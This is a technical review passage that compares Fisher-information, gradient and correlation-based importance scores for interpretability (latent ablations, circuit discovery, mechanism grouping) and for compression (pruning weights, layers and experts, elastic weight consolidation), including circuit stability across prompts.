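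None of the main studies tests the empirical Fisher by name, but some of their results apply to it. On a single prompt with one correct answer, the empirical Fisher score of a gate is the square of the gate derivative $g$, so it ranks features in the same order as $|g|$. The two rankings can differ only when we average the scores over several prompts.

### Whole-output effects and targeted effects

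Picozzi ran 303 ablations of latents in Pythia-410M. Fisher information had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured KL divergence, compared with 0.896 for activation size. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.069 to 0.136. Picozzi chose the latents using one set of contexts and tested them on another.

Some of this agreement follows from how the score is defined. The score is $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta h^\top G\,\Delta h$, where $\Delta h$ is the change in the activations and $G$ is the Fisher matrix for those activations. This is the leading term in the Taylor series of the same divergence that Picozzi measured, so the two must agree when the change is small enough. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether switching off one latent is a small change. In this autoencoder, 32 latents are active at each token, so removing one probably leaves most of the representation in place.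 Agreement can be weaker for larger changes. When Cavanagh and colleagues replaced whole tokens, the average correlation was only 0.40. A rank correlation also does not measure whether the estimates are the right size.

Picozzi used the same ablations to measure the effect on a chosen set of tokens. Attribution patching, which estimates this effect to first order, had a correlation of 0.987 with its absolute size. A ratio based on the Fisher score had a correlation of only 0.525. If $q$ is the gradient of the objective defined by the chosen tokens, the ratio is

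$$\frac{(q^\top \Delta h)^2}{\Delta h^\top G\,\Delta h}.$$

The ratio measures how selective an effect is, and Picozzi found that it did this well. Its correlation with the share of the total probability change that fell on the chosen tokens was 0.935, compared with 0.506 for attribution patching. The ratio cannot measure how large an effect is, because doubling $\Delta h$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by four.

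The three-class example shows how the two scores can disagree. Suppose we care only about the first logit. Feature A adds 1 to it and does nothing else, while feature B adds 2 to it and subtracts 4 from the third logit. Attribution patching ranks B first because its effect on the first logit is twice as large. But B has a Fisher information of 3.4, compared with 0.21 for A, so the ratio is 1.2 for B and 4.8 for A. Attribution patching is better for finding the latents that most influence an answer, and the ratio is better for finding those that change the answer while disturbing little else.

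### Gradients and correlations as predictors

Researchers often look for latents whose activity correlates with a model's behaviour, then ablate or amplify them to change that behaviour. Guo and colleagues tested whether such correlations predict the effect of an ablation as well as gradients do. They used autoencoders for four language models and eleven tasks, ranging from naming a country's capital to subtracting two-digit numbers. They estimated the first-order effect of an intervention on the log-probability of the answer and compared it with the actual change when they set one latent to zero.

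The gradient prediction was the first-order estimate for each prompt. The correlational prediction came from a probe, a linear regression of the answer's log-probability on the latent's score at the last token. Effects in the table are in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability within a task.

| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sign, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
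| Correct sign, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Correlation with true effect, gradient | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Correlation with true effect, probe | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.42 |
| Mean absolute error, gradient | 0.026 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.009 |
| Mean absolute error, probe | 0.329 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.308 |

The probe's sign accuracy is far below the 50% expected from guessing because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe uses only the last token, where many latents are never active. Probes that averaged over all tokens avoided most of this problem, but they still overstated the effects, and their signs differed from those of the gradient estimate for 16% to 54% of latents. Correlations are therefore a weak measure of these effects, though not as weak as the probe's sign accuracy suggests.

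Correlations can fail to predict the effect of an ablation even with unlimited data. Suppose two activations are equal on every prompt and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first activation finds a slope of 1, but changing that activation alone has no effect. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an ablation moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary across natural prompts, data from those prompts cannot determine the size or even the sign of its effect. The gradient can determine both, at least for small changes, because it depends on the network's computation.

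The order of averaging and multiplying also matters. Guo and colleagues replaced each prompt's gradient with the average gradient over similar prompts, which raised the error from 0.026 to 0.054 in GPT-2 and from 0.009 to 0.032 in Llama-3.1-8B, with smaller increases in the Gemma models. A latent's activation and its gradient can vary together, so we should multiply them on each prompt before averaging. The same applies to the empirical Fisher, which averages the square of that product.

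In the Gemma models, the gradient predicted the sign of an effect much more reliably than its size. To test the gradient-based linear estimate, Guo and colleagues added multiples of each latent's direction at the last token. With very small steps, the estimate was almost exact. With steps as large as the latent's highest observed activation, it had the right sign for about 95% or more of latents, but its error exceeded half the predicted effect for up to 24% of latents. With steps five times that size, the error was this large for about two-thirds or more of latents.

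Guo and colleagues also compared ways of choosing latents to ablate together. For each task, they chose at most ten latents using some of the prompts, then ablated the whole set on other prompts. In all 28 combinations of model and task, the sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe coefficients. In 23 of the 28, they also had larger effects than sets chosen by a statistical measure that accounts for dependence between latents, but the confidence interval for the average difference included zero.

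This comparison favoured the gradient method, which chose the set of latents with the largest total predicted effect and so tended to pick latents that push the answer in the same direction. The other methods ranked latents separately and could combine ones with opposite effects. The empirical Fisher could also combine latents with opposite effects, because squaring discards the sign, which is the part of the effect that the gradient predicted best.

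### Effectiveness and helpfulness in a small transformer

Small models allow exact measurements on a scale that would be impractical in large ones. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and rewrote its MLP layer as 4,096 sparse features. They then multiplied the weight matrices between its tokens, positions, features and output logits to calculate the weights of about 331 million direct connections.

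They scored these connections in two ways. Effectiveness is the Fisher estimate of the KL divergence from removing a connection, averaged over text. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the connection is removed, so a harmful connection has negative helpfulness. They could practically estimate effectiveness for all the connections, but measuring helpfulness usually requires ablating each one separately.

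The exception is a connection that ends at a logit, because the exact formula for features that act directly on the logits gives the change in loss.

The largest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows it in the training data, so this connection can only do harm. Ranking the connections from "IN" by effectiveness instead puts plausible continuations in capital letters at the top. "T" comes first, and "E", which completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", comes second.

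Some large weights are useful. For example, one feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest connections to Chinese punctuation and character fragments, and these connections lower the loss. Ranking that feature's connections by effectiveness instead of by weight hardly changes the list.

Ranking by effectiveness doesn't remove every harmful connection, because the score doesn't measure whether a change in the output is an improvement. One feature responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights are on connections to Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moves those connections down the list, but the feature's most harmful connections remain mixed with helpful ones near the top.

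### The cost of determining a sign

A typical connection helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so it takes a lot of text to tell whether it helps on average. Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens for each of 7,765 sampled connections. When they divided the text into batches of 16,384 tokens, a connection's effect usually varied widely between batches, on both sides of zero, even if its overall average was clearly positive.

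A billion tokens make about 61,000 such batches. If the batches are independent, a 95% confidence interval excludes zero when the average effect is at least 0.8% of the standard deviation between batches. About 6 million tokens would be enough to detect an average effect of 10% of that standard deviation.

A connection's effect can have a statistically clear sign and still be too small to matter. The model's loss is 4.94 nats per token lower than that of uniform guessing. If all 331 million connections shared this gain equally, each would contribute about 0.000000015 nats per token. Turner and colleagues use this figure as one yardstick for separating noticeable effects from negligible ones.

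### Pruning by effectiveness

Turner and colleagues also removed connections in order of effectiveness, lowest first, and measured the loss on text they had not used for scoring.

| Connections removed | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage at every level. This is good evidence for the Fisher score as a pruning criterion in this model, even though the score estimates the change in the output and the test measured the loss. The two were closely related here because most of the connections' influence was helpful. In the sample of 7,765 connections, the total benefit from helpful connections was about 13 times the total harm from harmful ones. Because the Fisher score ignores the direction of the effect, it would be a less reliable guide to the loss in a model where harmful connections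 had more influence.

Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would allow much more pruning. Almost half the sampled connections were helpful on average. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would require 2.4% of the connections, but that is still about 8 million, almost three times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping 99% would require 13.6%. These estimates add up the effects of individual connections, so they ignore interactions between connections removed together.

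The Fisher score also agreed closely with two measures that Anthropic's interpretability team had used before. Expected residual attribution (ERA) multiplies a connection's weight by a measure of how active its two ends are together, and target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) also accounts for the target's activity. The version of ERA tested shared some of the Fisher score's improvements, such as calculating exactly whether a feature would switch on or off, so the agreement may be closer than it would be with the original formula. Turner and colleagues say that readers should not make much of the change from ERA to the Fisher score, and they expect more progress from finding better features than from refining the score.

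### Choosing a circuit

Researchers often use importance scores to find a circuit, a small set of components and connections that can perform a task largely without the rest of the model. Finding a circuit differs from predicting the effect of a single ablation, because researchers remove everything outside the circuit at once. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare methods for finding circuits. They tested four models on naming the recipient of a gift, arithmetic, simple questions about colours and school science questions.

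The benchmark replaces the activations outside the circuit with their values on a matched prompt, usually one that has a different answer. It then measures $m$, the difference between the logits of the two answers. For a circuit $C$, the faithfulness score is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. A score of 1 means that the circuit gives the same logit difference as the full model. Mueller and colleagues measured $f$ for circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the connections and summarised the results in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of $f$ against circuit size, and the circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1.

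For example, suppose the logit difference is 3 in the full model and −3 with everything replaced. A circuit with a difference of 2 has $f = 0.83$. Another circuit, which leaves out a harmful component, might have a difference of 4 and so $f = 1.17$. The second circuit scores better on CPR because it performs better than the full model. The two score equally on CMD because both are 0.17 away from the full model's value of 1. CPR is therefore better suited to finding the parts that help with a task, and CMD to explaining everything the model does on the task, including its mistakes.

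The table shows CMD (lower is better) for some of the tests, with the average over all 11 combinations of model and task in the last column. All the methods use a matched prompt to choose the circuit unless marked otherwise.

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, colours | Llama-3.1, hard science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run | – |
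| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Same, with mean activations | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.39 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients over inputs, with five points on the path, performs best on average on both measures. Its lead over edge attribution patching on CMD comes from one test, naming with Qwen-2.5. Without that test, the averages are 0.073 for integrated gradients and 0.068 for edge attribution patching, which needs only one backward pass. The choice of substitute made a much larger difference. Circuits chosen with mean activations did worse on average, as expected when the test itself uses matched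 prompts. Scoring whole components did worse still, probably because adding a component to the circuit also adds all its outgoing connections.

Exact patching did best for GPT-2 but poorly for Qwen-2.5, even though it measures the effect of each connection without approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow. They also point out that the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. For example, if each of two connections can compensate for the loss of the other, exact patching can give both a score of zero, but a circuit that leaves out both will fail.

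The benchmark's original comparison does not include a Fisher score. A squared score cannot distinguish helpful connections from harmful ones, so it would suit CMD better than CPR. Even for CMD, it rates each connection separately, so it could miss how the effects of the selected connections reinforce or cancel one another.

More recent work has improved on the original methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well. However, the filter that Nikankin and colleagues used improved CPR but often worsened CMD.

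*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) applied relevance patching to the benchmark's tests on Llama 3.1. It also notes that edge attribution patching differs from the benchmark's one-step version of integrated gradients, though the two might seem identical. The first takes the gradient on the original prompt, and the second takes it on the matched prompt. The three-class example shows how much this choice can matter. When the first class is correct 40% of the time, the gradient at the intact network predicts a change in loss of −0.300, and the gradient with the feature removed predicts −0.062. The true change is −0.184, very close to the average of the two.

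*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns its scores through training instead of calculating them from a formula. The paper extended the benchmark to individual neurons and sparse autoencoder latents, and it retuned the gradient methods instead of reusing the published results. Its ranking of components differed from those of other methods mainly in the MLP layers. This fits the finding by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues that attribution patching was accurate for most attention outputs but often very inaccurate for MLP outputs.

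### Grouping features into mechanisms

Researchers have also used Fisher information to decide which parts of a network belong together. Mayner describes a case where this clearly failed in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an informal report hosted by the interpretability company Goodfire. Mayner started with networks whose weights other researchers had already split into many simple pieces, and tried to group the pieces into mechanisms that each perform one function.

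Mayner compared ten measures of similarity between two pieces. Fisher cosine compares the directions in which the pieces change the output. Coactivation measures whether the network needs them on the same inputs. K-FAC, an approximation to the Fisher matrix of the weights, combines information about a layer's inputs with information about its effect on the output. The table gives the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the groups match the known mechanisms perfectly and about 0 when they match no better than chance.

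| Similarity measure | 20 published networks | 27 artificial test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Coactivation | 0.992 | −0.002 |
| K-FAC | 0.248 | 0.314 |
| Fisher cosine | −0.012 | 0.361 |

Mayner predicted before the experiment that Fisher cosine would beat coactivation, but it did no better than chance on the published networks. Fisher cosine recovered some of the structure in the artificial cases. Coactivation carried no useful information there, so those results do not show that Fisher cosine can beat a working alternative.

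One reason for the failure is that two mechanisms can respond to different inputs but have the same effect on the output. Suppose one feature raises the first logit when the input mentions a city, and another raises it by the same amount when the input mentions a river. Their Fisher cosine is high because their effects point in the same direction, but coactivation can be used to distinguish them. In artificial cases of this kind, coactivation scored 0.484 higher than Fisher cosine when the triggers were independent.

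This is only weak evidence against Fisher information as a measure of importance. Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores size, which is what an importance score measures. A feature that adds 0.1 to the first logit and one that adds 1 have a cosine similarity of 1, although their Fisher scores differ by a factor of 100.

Mayner also tested the groupings on a language model with 67 million parameters, whose true mechanisms are unknown. Mayner kept different numbers of groups active and measured the KL divergence from the full model's predictions. Groups based on coactivation preserved the predictions better than those based on Fisher cosine or K-FAC. A control that ignored the direction of each piece's effect did worse than coactivation but better than both Fisher-based measures.

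## Tests on weights, layers and experts

Importance scores are used in both compression and continual learning. Engineers compress a network by deleting weights or whole layers, or by storing the weights less precisely, and a good score identifies where this will do little damage. In continual learning, a network must learn new tasks while still performing well on old ones, and a good score identifies the weights that can safely change. Several studies in these fields test the empirical Fisher itself, but most studies of features and connections do not.

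### Scores for deleting a weight

A gate on a weight $w$ multiplies it by $m$, so each derivative with respect to the gate brings out a factor of $w$. Closing the gate changes the loss $L$ by about

$$\Delta L \approx -w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} + \frac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w^2}.$$

The first term is the first-order pruning score. According to *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023), it is the most common way to estimate the change in loss. It assumes that the slope of the loss stays constant as $w$ goes to 0. The score's average is close to zero in a fully trained network, so many methods use its absolute value or square. With a squared first-order score, Molchanov and colleagues cut the parameters of the image classifier ResNet-101 by 30%, and its error rose from 22.63% to 22.65%.

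Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, proposed the second term as an alternative to treating the largest weights as the most important. Gollini Navarrete, Cuadrado and colleagues (2025), in *Fishing For Cheap And Efficient Pruners At Initialization*, list its three assumptions:

- Training has converged, so the first-order term is negligible.
- The loss is quadratic between the current weight and zero.
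- The second derivatives for pairs of weights are negligible, so the diagonal of the Hessian is enough.

*Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning* introduced Fisher pruning, which replaces the second derivative with the weight's empirical Fisher entry, giving the score $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2\tilde F_{ww}$. This substitution also requires the labels to match the model's predictions. Gollini Navarrete and colleagues note that adding the first-order term made the pruning worse in practice. This is plausible, since an estimate of that term is mostly noise near convergence.

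*Second order derivatives for network pruning* argues against the diagonal assumption. Its method, optimal brain surgeon, adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each deletion. The score for a weight is $w^2/(2[H^{-1}]_{ww})$, where $H$ is the full Hessian. Suppose two weights have nearly the same effect, so that $H$ has ones on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, and the first weight is 1. Deleting it raises the loss by 0.5 if the second weight stays fixed, but by only 0.095 if the second weight can increase by 0.9. The diagonal score estimates the increase in loss immediately after deletion, which can be much larger than the increase that remains after the other weights adjust.

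Ranking weights individually can also remove too many from one layer. Gradient-based scores tend to be low in wide layers, so pruning an untrained network by these scores can delete almost an entire layer and leave the network unable to learn. Gollini Navarrete and colleagues avoided this by training for one epoch before pruning.

### The size of the change

The quantity $\tfrac{1}{2}F_{ww}\,\delta^2$ estimates the effect of changing a weight by a small amount $\delta$. Deleting the weight sets $\delta = -w$, which gives the pruning score. Squared gradients alone leave out $\delta$, so they rank weights by the damage from changing each one by the same amount. For example, one weight might be 0.01 with a Fisher entry of 4, and another might be 1 with a Fisher entry of 0.04. The first weight's squared gradient is 100 times larger, but the estimated damage from deleting it is 0.0002, compared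 with 0.02 for the second.

When engineers quantise a network, storing its weights with fewer bits, $\delta$ is the rounding error. Removing one bit roughly doubles the gap between neighbouring values, which quadruples the average squared error. In *FIT*, Zandonati, Pol and colleagues (2022) multiply the sum of each layer's empirical Fisher entries by its average squared rounding error, and report that the result can predict a quantised network's performance without retraining. The layers' Fisher sums were very similar to the corresponding sums from the Hessian in three image classifiers, and proportional to them in a fourth. This supports using the empirical Fisher to compare layers, but it is weaker evidence for using it to compare individual weights, because errors in individual Fisher entries can average out in a sum.

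### Elastic weight consolidation

Van de Ven used two benchmarks, Split MNIST (handwritten digits) and Split CIFAR-10 (small photographs), to test the main ways of computing the Fisher entries in the elastic weight consolidation penalty. Each benchmark divides ten classes into five tasks of two classes, which the network learns in turn. At test time, the network receives each image with a label for its task. The table gives the final accuracy, averaged over 30 runs at the best penalty strength for each method, with standard errors.

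| Scores in the penalty | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Fisher | 99.1 ± 0.2 | 84.9 ± 0.7 |
| Exact Fisher, 500 inputs | 98.9 ± 0.2 | 84.6 ± 0.7 |
| Sampled labels | 99.1 ± 0.1 | 83.8 ± 0.7 |
| Empirical Fisher | 99.1 ± 0.1 | 83.3 ± 0.8 |
| Squared batch gradients | 99.1 ± 0.2 | 83.4 ± 0.7 |
| No penalty | 85.4 ± 0.9 | 69.5 ± 1.3 |

The methods performed equally well on Split MNIST, which may be too easy to separate them. On Split CIFAR-10, both exact versions performed better, and van de Ven concludes that exact computation is substantially better, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. The exact Fisher beat the empirical Fisher by 1.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.0 if the runs were independent. The direction of the difference does agree with the theory, because after about 50 passes over each task's images the network probably fits most training labels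 too closely for the empirical Fisher to match the exact one.

Each penalty improved accuracy by about 14 points or more. The comparison does not include a penalty applied equally to every weight, so some of this gain may come simply from keeping the weights near their old values.

The best penalty strength varied far more than the accuracy, by orders of magnitude on Split MNIST. On Split CIFAR-10, squared batch gradients and the empirical Fisher also had different useful ranges. Tuning the strength cancels any constant error in the scale of the scores, so the accuracies in the table reflect only the scores' relative sizes. Van de Ven therefore warns against copying a penalty strength from another paper. When Li and colleagues used Adam's running average without rescaling it, their accuracy on 100 image classes was no better than the 61.8% they obtained without any protection.

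### Reusing Adam's squared gradients

Li and colleagues compared Adam's running average with the empirical Fisher in five applications. One of these, which they tested in two settings, involves merging several fine-tuned copies of a model into one. The first setting uses Fisher merging, which averages each weight across the copies, counting each copy's value in proportion to its Fisher score. If a weight is 1 in one copy and 3 in another, with scores of 9 and 1, the merged weight is 1.2 instead of the plain average of 2. The second setting uses a related formula that also includes the original model.

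The other applications were pruning, elastic weight consolidation, choosing which fine-tuned weights to keep and which to reset to their original values, and predicting which dataset a model should train on first to do well on another. The table shows percentage accuracy or similar test scores, except in the last row, which gives the average rank of the best dataset among 21 candidates (lower is better).

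| Application | Empirical Fisher | Adam's average | Simple alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging eight language models | 53.6 | 58.0 | 48.5 (plain average) |
| Merging text classifiers | 94.0 | 94.0 | 93.9 (plain average) |
| Pruning 75% of an image classifier | 64.8 | 63.9 | 58.8 (random choice) |
| Keeping selected fine-tuned weights | 82.4 | 82.3 | 73.2 (random choice) |
| Continual learning, 100 image classes | 76.0 | 75.3 | 61.8 (no penalty) |
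| Choosing a first dataset | 9.0 | 6.7 | 11.6 (largest dataset) |

Li and colleagues conclude that Adam's average can replace the empirical Fisher with almost no extra computation, and most of these results support that conclusion. They attribute the differences mainly to noise. When they used the most accurate checkpoint of each language model instead of the last, the empirical Fisher scored 59.0% in the first comparison and Adam's average scored 55.1%. After 10 epochs of training instead of 15, Adam's average was slightly better at pruning. Adam's average did much worse in one continual-learning test, where the network had to recognise digits with scrambled pixels without knowing which task they came from. Accuracy was 29.6% with Adam's average, 48.3% with the empirical Fisher and 46.7% without a penalty.

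These tests provide less evidence that either score measures importance well. Random selection is a weak baseline for pruning because it ignores even the size of the weights, and Li and colleagues did not test pruning by magnitude. When they removed only 25% of the weights, random selection did almost as well as the empirical Fisher (65.9% against 67.0%). In the second merging test, the scores hardly improved on a plain average. None of the six comparisons includes the true Fisher information, so they can't show how much using the data labels reduces accuracy.

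### Removing layers from robot models

Vision-language-action models take in camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. In *Drop-Then-Recovery*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested several importance scores on π0.5, one such model with 18 transformer blocks for language. They removed the lowest-scoring blocks, fine-tuned what remained, and measured how often the robot completed simulated tasks such as picking up objects.

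GateProbe, the paper's own score, puts a single gate on everything a block adds to the residual stream and averages the absolute gate derivative over batches of data. The other gradient scores in the table sum separate scores for the block's weights. The first-order version averages weight times gradient over the data before taking absolute values, so positive and negative effects can cancel. Both squared versions use the demonstrated movements as labels, as the empirical Fisher does, but they square the gradients of whole batches instead of individual examples. The table gives success rates after fine-tuning; the full model achieved 91.7%.

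| Score | 9 blocks removed | 12 removed | 16 removed | 17 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GateProbe | 94.0 | 92.1 | 92.2 | 88.7 |
| Weight times gradient | 94.2 | 92.0 | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Squared gradient times squared weight | 91.8 | 90.6 | 92.2 | 88.7 |
| Squared gradient alone | 94.2 | 91.6 | 84.2 | 88.7 |
| Measured loss without the block | 89.6 | 88.4 | 87.2 | 88.7 |
| Weight magnitude | 88.0 | 88.0 | 81.9 | 83.8 |

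Sun and colleagues consider GateProbe the most reliable of these scores, especially when few blocks remain. It was first or close to first in every setting, but the Fisher pruning score selected the same blocks when one or two remained, so GateProbe led that score only in the two milder settings, by 2.2 and 1.5 points. Each success rate comes from 800 trials, so the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 1.3 points, not counting variation between training runs. Including the squared weight lowered success in the two milder settings but raised it by 8 points when two blocks remained, so it is unclear whether to include it.

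The scores often selected nearly the same blocks. With nine blocks removed, GateProbe and the Fisher pruning score had eight of the nine remaining blocks in common. Simple rules that use no data also did well. Removing every other block gave 93.3%, better than the Fisher pruning score, and keeping only the first and last blocks gave 91.0%.

Direct ablation, which measures the loss without each block, chose worse blocks than GateProbe in three of the four settings. Sun and colleagues explain this by distinguishing importance from recoverability. A block can be important to the current network but easy to replace with further training. Removing blocks one at a time also misses their interactions, so the result does not mean that gradients estimate the immediate damage better than ablation does.

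Tests on a second robot model suggest that, after enough fine-tuning, a poor choice of blocks to remove can look as good as a careful one. In 50 trials of one set of tasks, the full model succeeded 98% of the time. When Sun and colleagues removed the four of its 32 language blocks that changed their input least, without retraining, success fell to 78%. Removing eight reduced it to 18%. But when they removed every other block, 16 in all, before fine-tuning, the model succeeded in every trial.

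### Trimming experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router picks which of the parallel blocks, or experts, process each token. He et al. compared scores by removing half the experts from Qwen1.5-MoE without retraining. They used the same 128 calibration examples and the same removal procedure for every score. The table gives percentage accuracy on arithmetic word problems (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and general knowledge (MMLU).

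| Score for each expert | Arithmetic | Programming | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 35.9 | 32.6 | 59.3 |
| How often the router selects it | 1.9 | 0.0 | 26.3 |
| Average weight from the router | 1.9 | 0.0 | 37.2 |
| Magnitude of its weights | 1.7 | 0.8 | 18.6 |
| Empirical Fisher, router weights | 16.9 | 12.9 | 39.4 |
| Empirical Fisher, expert weights | 18.0 | 12.9 | 37.9 |

The empirical Fisher did much better on arithmetic and programming, even though this version leaves out the size of the weights. Its advantage nearly disappeared in a second model, OLMoE, where it averaged 18.0% over nine benchmarks and both router-based scores averaged 17.1%. None of the competing scores uses gradients, so the comparison is evidence for measuring an expert's effect on the loss, but not for choosing the empirical Fisher over a first-order score or the true Fisher information.

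He et al. also used the empirical Fisher to score the 1.35 million hidden units inside the experts of Qwen1.5-MoE. Switching off the 12 highest-scoring units reduced accuracy on arithmetic from 35.9% to 0.8%, but on general knowledge only from 59.3% to 53.4%. A simpler score, such as average activation, might also have identified these units, because their average activations were between 7 and 450 times the median. One part of the Fisher score contains the squared activation, so strongly active units tend to score highly. He et al. acknowledge this link but did not test the effect of switching off 12 other highly active units.

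Fine-tuning narrowed the differences between scores here too. Pruning by weight magnitude left both models with about 2% accuracy on arithmetic, but one of them recovered to 40.6% after fine-tuning, compared with 46.4% for the same model pruned by the empirical Fisher.

### Task accuracy and the ranking of features

Accuracy can also change for reasons unrelated to which parts a network needs. When He and colleagues used empirical Fisher scores to choose half the experts in the larger Qwen3-30B for removal, the pruned model's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 61.9% to 93.4%. They suggest that pruning causes such gains by removing unwanted behaviors, such as taking shortcuts or answering in the wrong format. A score that selected the experts behind those behaviors for removal would do well on this test even if it misranked the parts that do the arithmetic.

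Even without such effects, a pruning test checks only which features fall on each side of a cutoff. Reversing the order of the features we keep would not change the pruned network. Many mistakes near the cutoff may also go unnoticed. He et al. removed about 4% of the hidden units in Qwen1.5-MoE, those that scored low on all eight of their benchmarks, and accuracy on knowledge and programming hardly changed. They removed tens of thousands of units, and the result would be the same however those units were ranked among themselves.

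A more direct test of a ranking compares each feature's score with the measured effect of removing that feature. Molchanov and colleagues did this for image classifiers and checked whether the measured effects depended on which images they used. The effects on training and test images had a correlation of 0.957. When they switched from training to test images, the correlations between the scores and the measured effects changed by only 0.04 on average, and the scoring methods ranked the same.

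## Stability under new data, retraining and analysis choices

In the image classifiers that Molchanov and colleagues tested, the importance of a feature hardly depended on which images they used. In language models, however, a ranking can change when we compute it on other prompts, retrain the network or change an analysis setting. Using more prompts reduces the effect of the choice of prompts, but not the effect of the training seed or the analysis settings.

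### New prompts

Méloux and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts is often about half the mean. When they estimated the effects from gradients with edge attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. The standard deviations and means were both smaller than for the exact effects, but the means shrank by a larger factor.

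An average effect can be estimated precisely even when the effect varies a lot between prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the standard error over 100 prompts is 5% of the mean. That is precise enough to tell a strong connection from a weak one, but not to reliably order two similar ones. If two connections have average effects of 1.00 and 0.95 that vary independently, 100 prompts will put them in the wrong order about 23% of the time. A circuit keeps only the connections above a cutoff, so small errors can add or remove connections near the cutoff.

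Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples of prompts for each combination of model and task, and found a new circuit on each sample using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with this index share about 72% of their connections. They also repeated the analysis with newly generated prompts and with paraphrases.

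| Task and model | Bootstrap samples | New prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Years, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Names, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Names, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not run |
| Verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not run |
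| Verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not run |
| *Average* | *0.56* | *0.79* | *0.80* |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average of 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only one of the eight combinations reached that minimum.

They take the higher overlap on new prompts and paraphrases as a sign that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual connections. But two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size, so the experiments probably differed in some other way too, such as the number of prompts. The quality of the circuits also suggests a difference between the experiments. On the naming task in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits from bootstrap samples gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the circuits from new prompts.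 The figure of 0.56 may therefore overstate the instability that a larger study would find.

Some of the unstable circuits also failed to reproduce the model's answers, but this doesn't explain all of the instability. When the task was to continue a range of years, the circuits' answers differed from the full model's on only 21% of prompts in both Llama models, yet the circuits' average overlap was 0.42 in one and 0.33 in the other.

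### Components and neurons

Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks are much more consistent across prompts than circuits made of neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares the two in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers took the top-scoring 10% of the model's parts as that prompt's circuit, then defined the task's circuit as the parts that appeared for at least half of the prompts. With integrated gradients, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of a prompt's circuit for heads and blocks, but only 3.9% for neurons. Relevance patching gave 78.4% and 4.5%. Random rankings would give about zero, because each part would appear for only a tenth of the prompts.

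However, the consistent components were not specific to the task. With integrated gradients, removing a task's own components reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's components. MLP blocks made up much of every circuit. The neuron circuits were far more specific, and removing the few neurons that recurred across prompts did more damage than removing the same number of random neurons.

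An average over many prompts can be stable even when circuits differ a lot from prompt to prompt. For example, a neuron that matters on one prompt in ten is missing from most prompts' circuits, but 1,000 prompts may be enough to measure its average effect well.

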